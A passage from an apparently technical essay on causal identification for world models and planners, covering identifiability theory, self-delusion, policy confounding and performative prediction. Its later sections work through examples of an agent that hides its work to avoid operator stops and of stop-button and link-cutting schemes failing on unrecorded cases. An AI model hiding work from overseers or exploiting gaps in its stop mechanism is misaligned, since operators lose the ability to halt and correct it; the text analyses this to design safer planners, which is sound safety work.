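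In the medical example, a single network trained to predict every step would learn P(z | x₁), which is not the effect of the first dose on pneumonia, because earlier pneumonia affects both the first dose and later pneumonia. The formula still gives the right answer for survival because the distortions in its two factors offset each other. But a planner whose reward also depended on avoiding pneumonia would use the wrong probability for that part of the reward.

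### What the complete algorithm guarantees

The back-door and front-door formulas each cover a limited family of graphs, and failing to find a formula by hand doesn't prove that none exists. The ID algorithm, which grew out of work by Jin Tian, Pearl and Ilya Shpitser, determines whether a formula exists for any graph without loops. It sorts the recorded variables into groups linked by chains of double-headed arrows, splits the distribution into one factor per group, and tries to compute the factors needed to answer the question.

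*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) proves that the algorithm is complete. If it returns a formula, that formula is correct for every model with the given graph. If it fails, it returns a structure called a hedge, from which one can construct two models that have the same records but different answers, so no other method could answer the question from the same graph and records. The paper also gives a version for questions that condition on observations, which a planner normally needs. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) extends the work to counterfactuals. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes free software that runs the algorithm, so builders don't have to work through it by hand.

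The simplest hedge consists of an arrow from A to Y and a hidden common cause of both, which is the graph of the factory with an unlogged sensor. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden fair coin determines the action in two models. If the action matches the coin, the outcome follows the same known rule in both models. If it doesn't, the outcome is always 0 in the first model and always 1 in the second. The action always matches the coin in the records, so the models produce identical data. But if someone sets the action to 1 from outside, it differs from the coin half the time, and the probability that the outcome is 1 is then 1/8 in the first model and 5/8 in the second.

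The guarantee covers only what follows from the graph. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) point out that an unidentifiable question can become identifiable under further assumptions about the mechanisms, such as that they are linear. The builder then has to defend those assumptions as well as the graph.

### Why a larger network does not help

The two factories showed that different causal models can fit the same records equally well, regardless of the network's size. Yu constructs one pair of environments for each way this can happen.

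| What is missing | Past policy | Outcome in one environment | Outcome in the other | Chance that Y=1 under do(A=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coverage | always A=0 | Y=0 after either action | Y=A | 0 or 1 |
| a record of the confounder | A=Z, for a hidden fair coin Z | Y=A | Y=Z | 1 or 1/2 |

In the coverage pair, every record has A=0 and Y=0, so the records give no information about action 1. In the confounder pair, which is the coin example from earlier, each action occurs half the time, so coverage is perfect.

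Recording Z would not be enough to distinguish the two environments in the confounder pair, because the data would still have a gap in coverage. The past policy always chose A equal to Z, and only a case in which they differ could distinguish the environments. Recording what a decision-maker looked at therefore helps only if the decision-maker sometimes acted differently on the same information.

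Yu also calculates the regret this ignorance causes, where regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best available one. Suppose the past policy always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A learner that has only the records, which are the same in both environments, must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both. Its regret is (1 − p)/2 where action 1 gives 1, and p/2 where it gives 0. These add up to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4 for any p. A learner that imitates the past policy has p = 0 and a worst-case regret of 1/2. Trying action 1 once reveals which environment the learner is in, and its regret can be zero from then on.

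This result concerns the worst case. A learner with good reason to expect one of the environments could do better on average, but that reason would have to come from outside the records. In the same way, choosing fast with probability p in the two factories gives an expected regret of 0.10p where slow is better and 0.22(1 − p) where fast is better. The worst-case regret is smallest at p ≈ 0.69, where it is still about 0.07, or seven failed batches in every hundred that the right speed would have prevented. Since outcomes there are partly random, it would take many trial batches rather than one to tell the factories apart.

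### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that such pairs exist for almost every causal model. If someone draws a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that information at one level of Pearl's hierarchy determines all the answers at a higher level.

Data from observation alone never determine what happens when a planner sets a variable. For any model whose variables are correlated, we can construct another in which a single hidden variable produces all the correlations and no recorded variable affects any other. Both models produce the same records, but in the second, setting one recorded variable has no effect on the others.

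The data can also fail to determine an action's effect when the action and outcome are uncorrelated. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are independent in the records and half of all patients recover. The treatment may do nothing, or giving it to everybody may raise the recovery rate to 3/4, and both possibilities fit the data exactly. An action may therefore have an effect even if it makes no difference to the predictions of a network trained on the records.

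Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related result with a different measure of size. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

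These theorems concern learning from records without causal assumptions. But if the builder assumes a causal graph with no hidden common causes, every interventional question is identifiable, provided that coverage holds. The builder computes the joint distribution after an intervention by multiplying each variable's probability given its direct causes, leaving out the factors for the variables that the planner sets.

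### Neural networks that carry the graph

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show how to build such a graph into a neural network. Their neural causal model has one small network for each recorded variable. Each network takes as inputs the variable's direct causes in the graph and some random numbers, and variables with a hidden common cause share a random input. After training the model on the records, a user answers a question about do(a) by replacing the network for A with the constant a. If the question is identifiable and the model matches the distribution of the records, the result is correct, even if the functions inside the networks are very different from the real mechanisms.

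The hierarchy theorem also applies to neural causal models when the graph is not given. Xia and colleagues prove that a neural causal model can represent any causal model with finitely many possible values at all three levels of the hierarchy, but training on recorded data almost never determines which neural model is correct.

They also turn the definition of identifiability into a test that needs no algebra. They train two copies of the model on the same records, pushing one towards the highest possible answer to the causal question and the other towards the lowest. If both copies can fit the records and still give different answers, the question is unidentifiable. If the answers converge, the question is identifiable and the common value is the estimate.

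Xia and colleagues tried this on eight small graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without. Over 3,000 rounds of training, the gap shrank slowly towards zero on the identifiable graphs, but grew quickly and stayed large on the others. The test never misclassified the graph with an arrow and a hidden common cause. For comparison, they trained an ordinary generative model and used its conditional prediction as if it were interventional. More data improved the model's fit to the records, but its estimate of the effect was wrong on three of the four identifiable graphs. The fourth had the structure of the alarm example, where the conditional and interventional predictions are the same.

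In practice the gap never reaches zero, so the user has to choose a threshold. The experiments used far fewer variables than a world model for a capable agent would have. The method also takes the graph as given, so if the builder leaves out a hidden common cause, the two copies will converge on a wrong answer.

### Small samples and one long run

The classical theory assumes unlimited data. Bynum and colleagues propose a finite version called computational identifiability. The user specifies a prior distribution over causal models, a class of estimators, a sample size, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ. The question counts as identifiable if a search finds an estimator that comes within ε of the true answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Bynum and colleagues search by training transformers to act as estimators. This lets them treat cases that the standard algorithms handle badly,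 including small samples, uncertain graphs and mixtures of observational and experimental data.

The verdict depends on the prior and the tolerance. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to the two factories, in which running fast changes the success rate by −0.10 and +0.22. An estimator that always returns +0.06 is within 0.16 of the truth in both, so the effect is "identifiable" at ε = 0.16, although we can't tell from the estimate which speed is better. For a planner, the tolerance has to be small enough to distinguish the better action from the worse one. If the prior omits the factory where slow is better, the search will accept the misleading answer from the log.

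Another standard assumption is that the records are independent samples from one distribution, as when each comes from a different patient. An agent's records usually don't meet this assumption, because they form one long run in which each state depends on the last. *Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) replaces the assumption with symmetries, changes that leave a mechanism unchanged. For instance, if a mechanism is the same at every time step, each step provides another observation of it.

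In one example, engineers want to upgrade one step of a production line that repeats three steps. They have records of the existing line and separate test results for the new step, some of them from experiments. They want to know the state of the upgraded line after four cycles, which nobody has observed. The method extracts each mechanism from any data in which it recurs, computes with the mechanisms, and combines them to express the question. On independent samples, it matches the standard theory and is complete.

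A world model that learns one transition function from thousands of time steps relies on such a symmetry. The assumption fails if, for example, the operator gradually learns to distrust the agent's messages, because early records then come from a different mechanism than late ones. Rabel and Runge's theory doesn't address coverage, so a builder has to check it separately. Work on transferring results between populations faces the same limits. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) gives guaranteed intervals for cases where no exact formula exists.

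### A checklist for the machine

The table shows the whole procedure applied to the original machine, once for a log that includes the sensor reading and once for the log the factory actually kept.

| Check | Sensor recorded | Sensor not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| What is the question? | the chance of success under do(fast) and do(slow) | the same |
| What does the graph contain? | arrows from condition to speed, from condition to success and from speed to success | the same arrows, with condition hidden |
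| Does "fast" in the log mean what the planner will do? | yes, if the operator changed nothing else | the same |
| Is there hidden confounding? | no, given the sensor reading | yes, by the machine's condition |
| Is there coverage? | yes, each speed has a probability of at least 0.1 in each condition | yes, each speed accounts for half of the log |
| Can the do-operator be removed? | yes, by the back-door formula | no, the graph is a hedge |
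| What is the answer? | 0.60 for fast and 0.70 for slow | undetermined: 0.60 and 0.70 fit the log, and so do 0.84 and 0.62 |

Even when the data include the sensor reading, the answer still depends on the few batches in which the operator broke the usual rule. A thousand batches include only 50 fast ones in bad condition and 50 slow ones in good condition, so the estimated advantage of the slow speed, 0.10, has a standard error of about 0.045. The builder would want several thousand batches before relying on it. If the planner can also read the sensor when it acts, it should use the success rate for each condition rather than the average.

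Because the sensor was not recorded, the builder has to change the data or the assumptions. The factory could start logging the sensor or set the speed at random for a while. It could also look for a logged intermediate variable, such as heat. In this machine, though, the front-door formula would apply only if the whole effect of speed passed through that variable.

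## How the agent's past policy distorts the answers

The factory's log is misleading because of the rule that chose the speeds. Most of an agent's training records also reflect a past policy, because a person, an older controller or an earlier version of the agent decided which actions to take and when. A builder who knows how that policy worked can often predict which of the network's answers will be too high and which too low.

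### An expert who knew where the prize was

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

A network trained on these records predicts the expert perfectly. Before the expert moves, the network gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the network predicts the prize with certainty, which is correct because this expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

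Now let the network choose the box. It has no information, so it picks either box with probability 1/2. If the surrounding program then feeds this choice back as though the expert had made it, the network again predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is 1/2. If θ is the number of the box with the prize, the difference is:

P(θ=1 | A=1) = 1

P(θ=1 | do(A=1)) = P(θ=1) = 1/2

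Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The system's own action serves as evidence of something that only the expert had seen.

A planner that relies on such a network also has no reason to gather information. Suppose it could pay a tenth of the prize's value to look inside the boxes first. It would assign a value of 0.9 to looking first and 1 to opening a box at random, while the true values are 0.9 and 0.5.

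As with the two factories, another mechanism would produce the same records. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice would determine where the prize was, and the network would be right to expect the prize in the chosen box.

### The agent's earlier actions as false evidence

A planner can make this mistake even if it treats its next action correctly as do(a). The network's input usually includes a history, and the history contains actions that the agent itself took earlier. If o_t is the observation that follows action a_t, the correct way to update the probability of a hidden variable θ is:

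P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · Π_t P(o_t | θ, earlier history, a_t)

Conditioning on the actions as well would add a factor P(a_t | θ, earlier history) for every step, which is the probability that the expert would have chosen a_t if θ were true. This factor belongs in the formula if the expert chose the action, but not if the agent did. An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but it learns nothing new from the fact that it took them.

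Ortega and colleagues compare the two updates on a slot machine with several arms, showing three runs of each method. A noisy expert knows which arm pays best, and a model of this expert has to play twenty rounds without knowing. When the model conditioned on its own past actions, it tended to repeat them, and in two runs it settled on a wrong arm. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms at first and ended up on the best one every time. In the last five rounds, it chose the best arm 5 times out of 15 with conditioning and 14 times out of 15 with intervening. Total winnings differed less, at 27 with conditioning and 32 with intervening out of a possible 60, because trying other arms reduced early winnings. Six short runs can only illustrate the effect, but the formula explains why it occurs.

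The same thing can happen when a language model serves as the world model, because its earlier output becomes part of its input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually had a reason to, so the model's later output relies on the guess as if it were evidence about who wrote the paper.

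They also measured the effect in a game with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need a second attempt. A model trained on their games is therefore too confident of success when it is only guessing the five random digits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted probabilities and the true ones was 1.39. It fell to 0.18 after further training on games that the model had played itself, labelled as failures if the lock stayed shut. The share of games the model solved hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

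Self-delusion does little harm if the observations soon reveal the hidden variable. If a camera shows where the prize is, the network's input already determines θ, so conditioning on the action gives the same answer as intervening.

### Recording what the policy reacted to

In these examples the past policy had information that the network lacked and used it well, so the network's forecasts are too optimistic. A policy that responds badly to hidden information makes the forecasts too pessimistic. *CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023), an early example from robotics, simulates a robot crossing a small grid, where a magnet next to one cell sometimes throws off its sense of direction by 90 degrees. The robot's reflexes make it likely to try moving up when this happens and unlikely to otherwise. In the resulting data, an attempt to move up from that cell works only 19% of the time, although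 it would work 72% of the time if a planner ordered it.

A planner that used the lower figure usually took a longer route and reached the goal in 42 of 100 runs. With the interventional figure, it took the short route every time and reached the goal in 53. The difference in successes could be due to chance, but the change of route is clear. The correction was possible because the training data included the directional error, which the robot's own sensors do not record.

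*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a general condition under which the past policy introduces no hidden confounding. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) requires that every recorded action have the form

a_t = π(g(H_t), ξ_t)

Here H_t is the network's input at time t, g(H_t) is the information the policy used from it, and ξ_t is randomness that, given H_t, is independent of how each possible action would turn out. Recorded actions may therefore depend only on the network's input and independent randomness, and coverage is a separate requirement.

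This shared-input condition allows hidden influences on the outcome as long as the policy did not react to them. An autopilot that steers from the same camera images as the network meets the condition, even if a current that neither can detect is pushing the boat. The condition fails if a skipper feels the current and steers against it.

To check the condition for a machine policy, the builder can read the code and list its inputs. For a human, the builder has to ask what the person could see, hear or already knew, and may never get a complete answer. Two violations are easy to miss:

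- The policy may have a longer memory than the network. If it reacted to a sensor reading from an hour ago and the network receives only the last ten minutes, the log is complete but the network's input is not.
- People may override the policy. If an operator slows the machine down after hearing a strange noise, the executed action depends on the noise. The log should keep both the action that the policy chose and the one that was carried out.

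When the condition fails, the builder has the same options as the factory that never logged its sensor readings, and can also ask an expert to correct the agent during training.

### Forecasts that assume the old policy will continue

The hidden variable can also be the policy itself. A network trained on the records of many people learns to treat an action as evidence about who is acting, and therefore about what that person will do next. This improves its predictions of people, but it distorts the score of a plan whose later steps the planner itself will choose.

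Douglas and colleagues call the result predictor-policy incoherence and demonstrate it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the records come from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the time after a first diamond, because they usually spoil the sequence later, and half the time after a first heart. A common way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it predict what a winner would have done. Among the winners, 1/3 started with a diamond and 2/3 with a heart, so the agent usually starts with a heart. If it did start with a diamond, it would play two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. The agent's forecast of its chance of winning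 is wrong because it assumes that a random player will finish the game.

When a few good players are added, the forecast also reflects inference about the player's policy. If one player in ten always plays diamonds and the rest choose at random, the predicted chance of winning is 0.39 after one diamond and 0.65 after two. The chance rises partly because the second diamond makes it more likely that the player is one of the good ones. A planner that is going to play diamonds anyway had a chance of 1 from the start.

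A planner avoids this problem if it uses the network only to predict the next state and works out the best continuation itself, as in Holtman's planning worlds. The distortion appears when the builder saves computation by training the network to predict a distant result, such as the final reward, directly from the present action. That prediction averages over everything the old policy might have done in between. To remove the distortion, the planner has to set the later actions too, as in the g-formula.

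Douglas and colleagues study another remedy, which is to retrain the predictor repeatedly on the agent's own successful games. They prove that this converges on an optimal policy if the initial policy has some chance of taking every action in every state. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the agent first imitates the winners, then rises to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 as it imitates its own wins.

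They also tried the method on noughts and crosses, starting with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. Against a random opponent, the model that imitated winners scored 0.71 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its score to 0.83. When it moved second, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.68. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theorem guarantees a decrease only in the limit.

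### When the situation fixes the action

As the card-playing agent improves, hearts disappear from its records. A skilled policy is often nearly deterministic, which creates a problem even if the network sees everything the policy saw. When each state always comes with the same action, the network can ignore the action without losing accuracy, as Holtman's lookup table does.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, write the extreme case as

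T̂(z, a) = T*(z, π(z))

where z is the state, T* the true dynamics and π the past policy. Whatever action the planner enters, this network returns the result of the action that the past policy would have taken. To a planner, all actions in a given state then have the same consequences, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this in trained networks by holding the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measuring how much the network's internal representation changed. One of their tasks is Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. An expert far from the block almost always heads towards it. In this task and three others, the representation changed less in regions where the goal tightly constrained the expert's behaviour. A small change in the representation shows the builder where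 to check the predictions, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because actions may really matter less in some regions.

The benchmark consists of eight variants of these four tasks. The physics stays the same, and each position, angle and action lies within the range of the training data, but many of the combinations are rare. Nam and colleagues trained five world models on images and three simpler predictors on the objects' true positions, using only the original tasks. They then planned with each model using a standard search procedure. The table gives the percentage of planning problems solved with three of the eight models.

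| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | AdaLN predictor (true positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, the original task | 84.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T: move to a corner without touching the block | 27.3 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T: push the block onto the target, turned the other way | 46.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg, the original task | 26.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 |
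| Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it away | 6.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 |

Much of LeWorldModel's drop on Avoid-T probably comes from difficulty reading unfamiliar images, rather than from having learned only to approach the block, because the predictor that receives the true positions trained on the same behaviour and solves every problem. The variants with contact are better evidence of a problem with the dynamics, since there the predictor with true positions gets worse too. Its short-range prediction error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, and 54 times as large on Extract-Peg as on Insert-Peg. The first ratio is so high partly because the error on Push-T was tiny; the mean squared error rose from 0.000005 to about 0.002. The expert's records did not determine the answer in these cases, but the results don't show whether the network ignored the action or took it into account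 and extrapolated badly.

Covering every combination of state and action would remove the problem, but Nam and colleagues point out that partial coverage can be enough. If an object's next position depends on only a few variables, those few need to have occurred together in training, but everything else can be new. This helps most with free movement, where the agent's next position depends on its present position and its action. It helps less when objects touch, because the result can depend on the shape, angle and speed of several objects at once. The network must also have learned which variables matter, and low error on the records does not guarantee that it has. Randomising some of the actions is the more direct remedy.

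### Predictions that affect what they predict

The agent's output may itself be a forecast. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when records can reveal the effect of such a prediction, which they write as

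E[Y | X=x, do(Ŷ=ŷ)]

where X stands for the recorded features of the person, Ŷ for the published prediction and Y for the outcome.

If the old model computed its predictions from the recorded features alone, the shared-input condition holds. But if the computation was deterministic, the effect is still unidentifiable, because two applicants with the same features always received the same prediction. We therefore can't tell from the records what a different prediction would have done.

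Suppose, for example, that the average outcome is b·x + c·ŷ, where x is a person's feature value and ŷ is the published prediction, and that the old model always published ŷ = x. The records then determine only the sum b + c. If the sum is 1.5, the records fit b = 1 and c = 0.5 as well as they fit b = 0 and c = 1.5. For people with x = 1, publishing 0 instead of 1 would lower the average outcome from 1.5 to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second.

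Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested such a case with census data and simulated outcomes. They fitted a regression to 200,000 records that included the published predictions, and it attributed the whole effect to the predictions. When a different model replaced the one making the published predictions, this regression made larger errors than one fitted without them. Logging the agent's output is therefore not enough if the output never varies independently of the situation.

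It is still necessary, and they prove that recorded predictions identify the effect in three situations. In the simplest, the old model added random noise to its predictions. The effect is then identifiable for every prediction the noise could have produced, and a small amount of noise was enough in their experiments.

The old model may also have been more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose it published ŷ = x + 0.2x², and the builder knows that the features affect the outcome linearly. Any curvature in the outcomes must then come from the prediction, and the builder can calculate c from its size. This method is unreliable for a large world model, because a network flexible enough to reproduce the old model can fit the curvature as a direct effect of the features instead, which leaves c undetermined.

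Finally, the system may have published only a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". Applicants just above and just below the threshold are almost identical but receive different decisions, so comparing them reveals the effect of the decision near the threshold. Extending the result to other applicants requires assuming that features and decision contribute separately to the outcome.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because errors grow with the distance from the old model's published outputs. The same reasoning applies to an agent's messages to its operator.

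### Training on the planner's own choices

Once a causal-surgery planner is in use, its choices become training data for the next round. One advantage over human data is that the builder knows exactly which inputs the planner uses. If the log keeps those inputs and the network receives them, the planner's decisions can meet the shared-input condition by design. But the planner takes only the highest-scoring action, so coverage shrinks.

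Both effects appear in the factory whose log omits the sensor. The network predicts a success rate of 0.84 for fast and 0.62 for slow, so the planner runs the next thousand batches fast. The planner doesn't use the sensor, so the machine's condition has no influence on the speed. About 600 of these batches succeed, which gives the correct interventional rate of 0.60 for fast, but the new data include no slow batches.

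If the builder now discards the old records for the fast speed and keeps the new ones, fast drops to 0.60, below the 0.62 recorded for slow. The planner switches and finds that slow really achieves 0.70. If the builder instead pools all the records, the confounded ones keep the estimate too high for a long time:

| Rounds of 1,000 batches run by the planner | Fast batches in the pool | Their success rate | Success rate of the 500 slow batches | Next choice |
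|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.840 | 0.620 | fast |
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.680 | 0.620 | fast |
| 3 | 3,500 | 0.634 | 0.620 | fast |
| 5 | 5,500 | 0.622 | 0.620 | fast |
| 6 | 6,500 | 0.618 | 0.620 | slow |

Pooling delays the switch by five rounds and reduces the number of successful batches by about 500. Labeling each record with the policy that chose its action would avoid this. Meanwhile, the share of slow batches in the pool has fallen from 50% to 7%.

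The planner recovers only because the log made the speed in use look better than it was. Taking an overrated action produces evidence against it, but the planner never tries an underrated one. If the log's estimate for slow had been 0.58, the planner would have stayed with fast in every later round, and its forecasts for fast would have kept getting more accurate.

Retraining also helps only if the new records show how the world responded to the agent's actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on a corpus containing its own text will merely confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues found that the padlock model became more accurate after training on its own games, but those records stated whether the lock had opened. Text that a model adds to a corpus often comes with no such record of the outcome.

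Retraining can reintroduce hidden confounding. Suppose a tool wears out over several weeks and nobody logs the wear. Fast batches begin to fail, the retrained network predicts worse results at the fast speed, and the planner switches to slow while the tool is still worn. The new records then associate the slow speed with a worn tool. This can happen without any change to the planner's code, because the planner's choices also depend on the network's weights, which carry information about earlier failures that may be missing from the network's current input. Logging the network's version shows that the choice of speed changed with retraining, but if the planner used only one speed with each version, the effect of speed still can't be separated from that of wear.

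Coverage shrinks even with better sensors. Suppose the factory had logged the sensor from the beginning and the planner can read it. The planner then runs fast in good condition and slow in bad, and succeeds 75% of the time. The old policy did the opposite in 100 of its 1,000 batches. After nine rounds under the planner, those 100 batches make up 1% of the records. If the builder trains only on the latest round, the training data contains none of them, and a network that predicts 0.9 for good condition and 0.6 for bad, whatever the speed, fits the data perfectly.

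Now suppose a new cooling system raises the success rate of fast batches in bad condition from 0.3 to 0.8. Running every batch fast would then succeed 85% of the time. The planner will not detect this, because it never runs fast in bad condition, and its forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 remain correct for the batches it does run.

Surgery can concentrate this loss of coverage on the operator's responses. In the overhaul example, the LCDT planner always prepares the parts and never writes the persuasive memo, so its new records contain only the operator's responses to prepared parts. But P0, the fixed distribution over the operator's decisions, also depends on the response to a memo. If the network no longer distinguishes the two actions, it will predict approval with probability 0.5 after either one, and P0 will drift from 0.7 to 0.5 even though the operator has not changed.

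## Holding the operator's input fixed and cutting single paths

An ordinary planner predicts the consequences of an action, including the operator's reaction. A planner that cuts the link to the operator must instead predict what would happen if the agent took one action while the operator responded as if the agent had taken another. Ordinary records may contain no such case, because real operators respond to what the agent actually does.

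### Hidden work and a stop that never happened

Suppose an agent can work openly, which yields 10 units, or hide its work, which yields 8 because concealment takes effort. The operator stops open work 30% of the time and never stops hidden work. A stopped task yields nothing. An ordinary planner scores open work at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and hidden work at 8, so it hides its work.

The designers now cut the link from the agent's action to the operator's decision and hold the chance of a stop at 0.3 for both actions. Open work still scores 7. Hidden work scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6, so the agent works openly.

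The zero in that last sum doesn't come from the records, which cover only three of the four combinations:

| | Operator lets the task run | Operator stops the task |
|---|---|---|
| Open work | 10 | 0 |
| Hidden work | 8 | never recorded |

If the network predicts x units for hidden work that the operator stops, hiding scores 5.6 + 0.3x. This exceeds 7 once x is above about 4.7. Many rules fit the three recorded cells exactly and still disagree about the fourth:

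| Rule that the network might learn | x | Score for hiding | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a stop ends all output | 0 | 5.6 | open work |
| a stop takes 10 units off the output | −2 | 5.0 | open work |
| hidden work yields 8, whatever the operator does | 8 | 8.0 | hidden work |

A network could easily learn the rule in the last row, since knowing that the work was hidden is enough to predict the recorded result perfectly. The planner would then give hiding the same score as before the surgery. A test on held-out records would reveal no error.

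In this example the builder can avoid the problem by writing the zero into the planner's program, because everybody knows what a button that cuts the power does. The builder can't do the same for a complaint or a request to change course, because its effect depends on what people do next.

The safety interlock agent has a similar gap in its records, which contain no work after a press, but here the danger is a prediction that is too low. In its planning world a press doesn't interrupt the work, so open work should score 10 and hidden work 8. If the network predicts y units for open work that continues after a press, open work scores 7 + 0.3y, which exceeds 8 only if y is above 3.3. If the network has learned from the records to predict y = 0, the agent chooses hidden work.

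Random exploration is a poor way to fill this gap, since an agent that sometimes acts after a press doesn't have a reliable stop button. Holtman allows the agent's initial record to include earlier runs in a simulator, where a simulated agent could safely keep acting after a press. Another option is to remove the button's state from the network's input. The network then predicts from the executed action alone, and in the records the null action yields nothing while open work yields 10. This is sound only if a press is otherwise unrelated to what happens next. But people usually press a stop button because they have noticed something wrong, and they will do something else if the button appears not to work.

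### The stop rate depends on the past policy

The rate of 0.3 is the operator's stop rate for open work. If half of the recorded work was hidden, the stop rate over all the records is 0.15. At that rate, open work scores 8.5 and hidden work scores 6.8 + 0.15x, so hidden work scores higher only if x is above 11.3. The lower rate makes the planner less sensitive to errors about the missing combination, but it reflects the old agent's habits as much as the operator's.

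The agent's choice can depend on which rate the builder uses. Suppose hidden work partly survives a stop, so the true value of x is 5. At a rate of 0.3, hiding scores 7.1 and open work scores 7. At a rate of 0.15, hiding scores 7.55 and open work scores 8.5. If the builder re-estimates the rate after every round from the latest records alone, the agent will switch back and forth, because the estimated rate is 0.3 after a round of open work and 0 after a round of hidden work.

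The builder can prevent this by defining the rate for a named action, for example by always using P(stop | do(open work)). But that probability is itself an interventional prediction. If the old agent worked openly only when a task was going well, the recorded stop rate for open work underestimates it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of learning people's responses from logs. It describes a model trained on users' past interactions with a recommender to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift their preferences. In experiments with simulated users, the model's predictions were accurate enough to train recommenders that avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. With real logs, the estimates would also depend on whether the old recommender had reacted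 to unrecorded signals.

### Operators stop work for reasons

So far the stops in the example could have been random. Suppose instead that 30% of tasks have a fault, and that the operator notices the fault in open work and stops exactly those tasks. The log has no record of faults. The 10 units recorded for completed open work are then the yield of only the tasks without faults.

If a faulty open task would have yielded 5 units when left to run, letting every open task run would yield an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 units. A planner needs this average if its planning world stops tasks at random, because such a world lets faulty tasks run as often as sound ones. Open work then scores 0.7 × 8.5 = 5.95. The operator never stopped any hidden work, so its figure needs no correction and its score remains 5.6.

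The advantage of open work has therefore shrunk from 1.4 units to 0.35. The agent now hides if the predicted x for the missing combination reaches 1.2, where previously it had to reach 4.7.

As in the LCDT formula, the planner needs P(Y | do(a), do(i)), but a network trained on the log estimates P(Y | a, i). The two would differ here even if the old agent had chosen its actions at random, because the fault affects both the operator's input and the outcome. To close this gap, either the log has to include what the operator saw, or somebody has to randomise the stops as well as the actions.

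### When single experiments reveal a joint effect

Saengkyongam and Silva (2020) prove in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* that combining an experiment that sets only the agent's action with one that sets only the operator's input is not, in general, enough to determine the effect of setting both.

Their counterexample has a hidden variable U, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Without intervention, X₁ equals U, and X₂ is 1 exactly when X₁ and U are both 1. In the first model, the outcome Y is 1 exactly when X₁, X₂ and U are all 1. In the second, Y is 1 exactly when X₂ and U are both 1, whatever the value of X₁. The two models agree on data collected without intervention and on every experiment that sets only X₁ or only X₂. But if an experiment sets X₁ to 0 and X₂ to 1 together, Y is never 1 in the first model and is 1 with probability p in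 the second.

This has the same form as the hidden-work example, if X₁ = 1 means open work and X₂ = 1 means a stop. In the records, a stop never follows hidden work. The experiment that forces X₂ to 1 produces cases with X₁ = 0, but only when U is 0, and then Y is 0 in both models. Seeing the missing combination is therefore not always enough to tell the models apart, because a confounder may determine when it appears.

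Saengkyongam and Silva also give conditions under which the joint effect does follow. They assume that the causal graph is known and has no loops, and that each variable equals a function of its causes plus a noise term. The noise terms may be correlated, which represents hidden confounding, but they must jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For two variables, the average outcome in the records is then

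E[Y | x₁, x₂] = f(x₁, x₂) + E[U_Y | x₁, x₂]

where f is the joint effect that the planner wants and U_Y is the noise in the outcome. The last term is the bias due to confounding. Under the Gaussian assumption it is a linear function of the noise in X₁ and X₂, so the analyst has to find only a few covariances.

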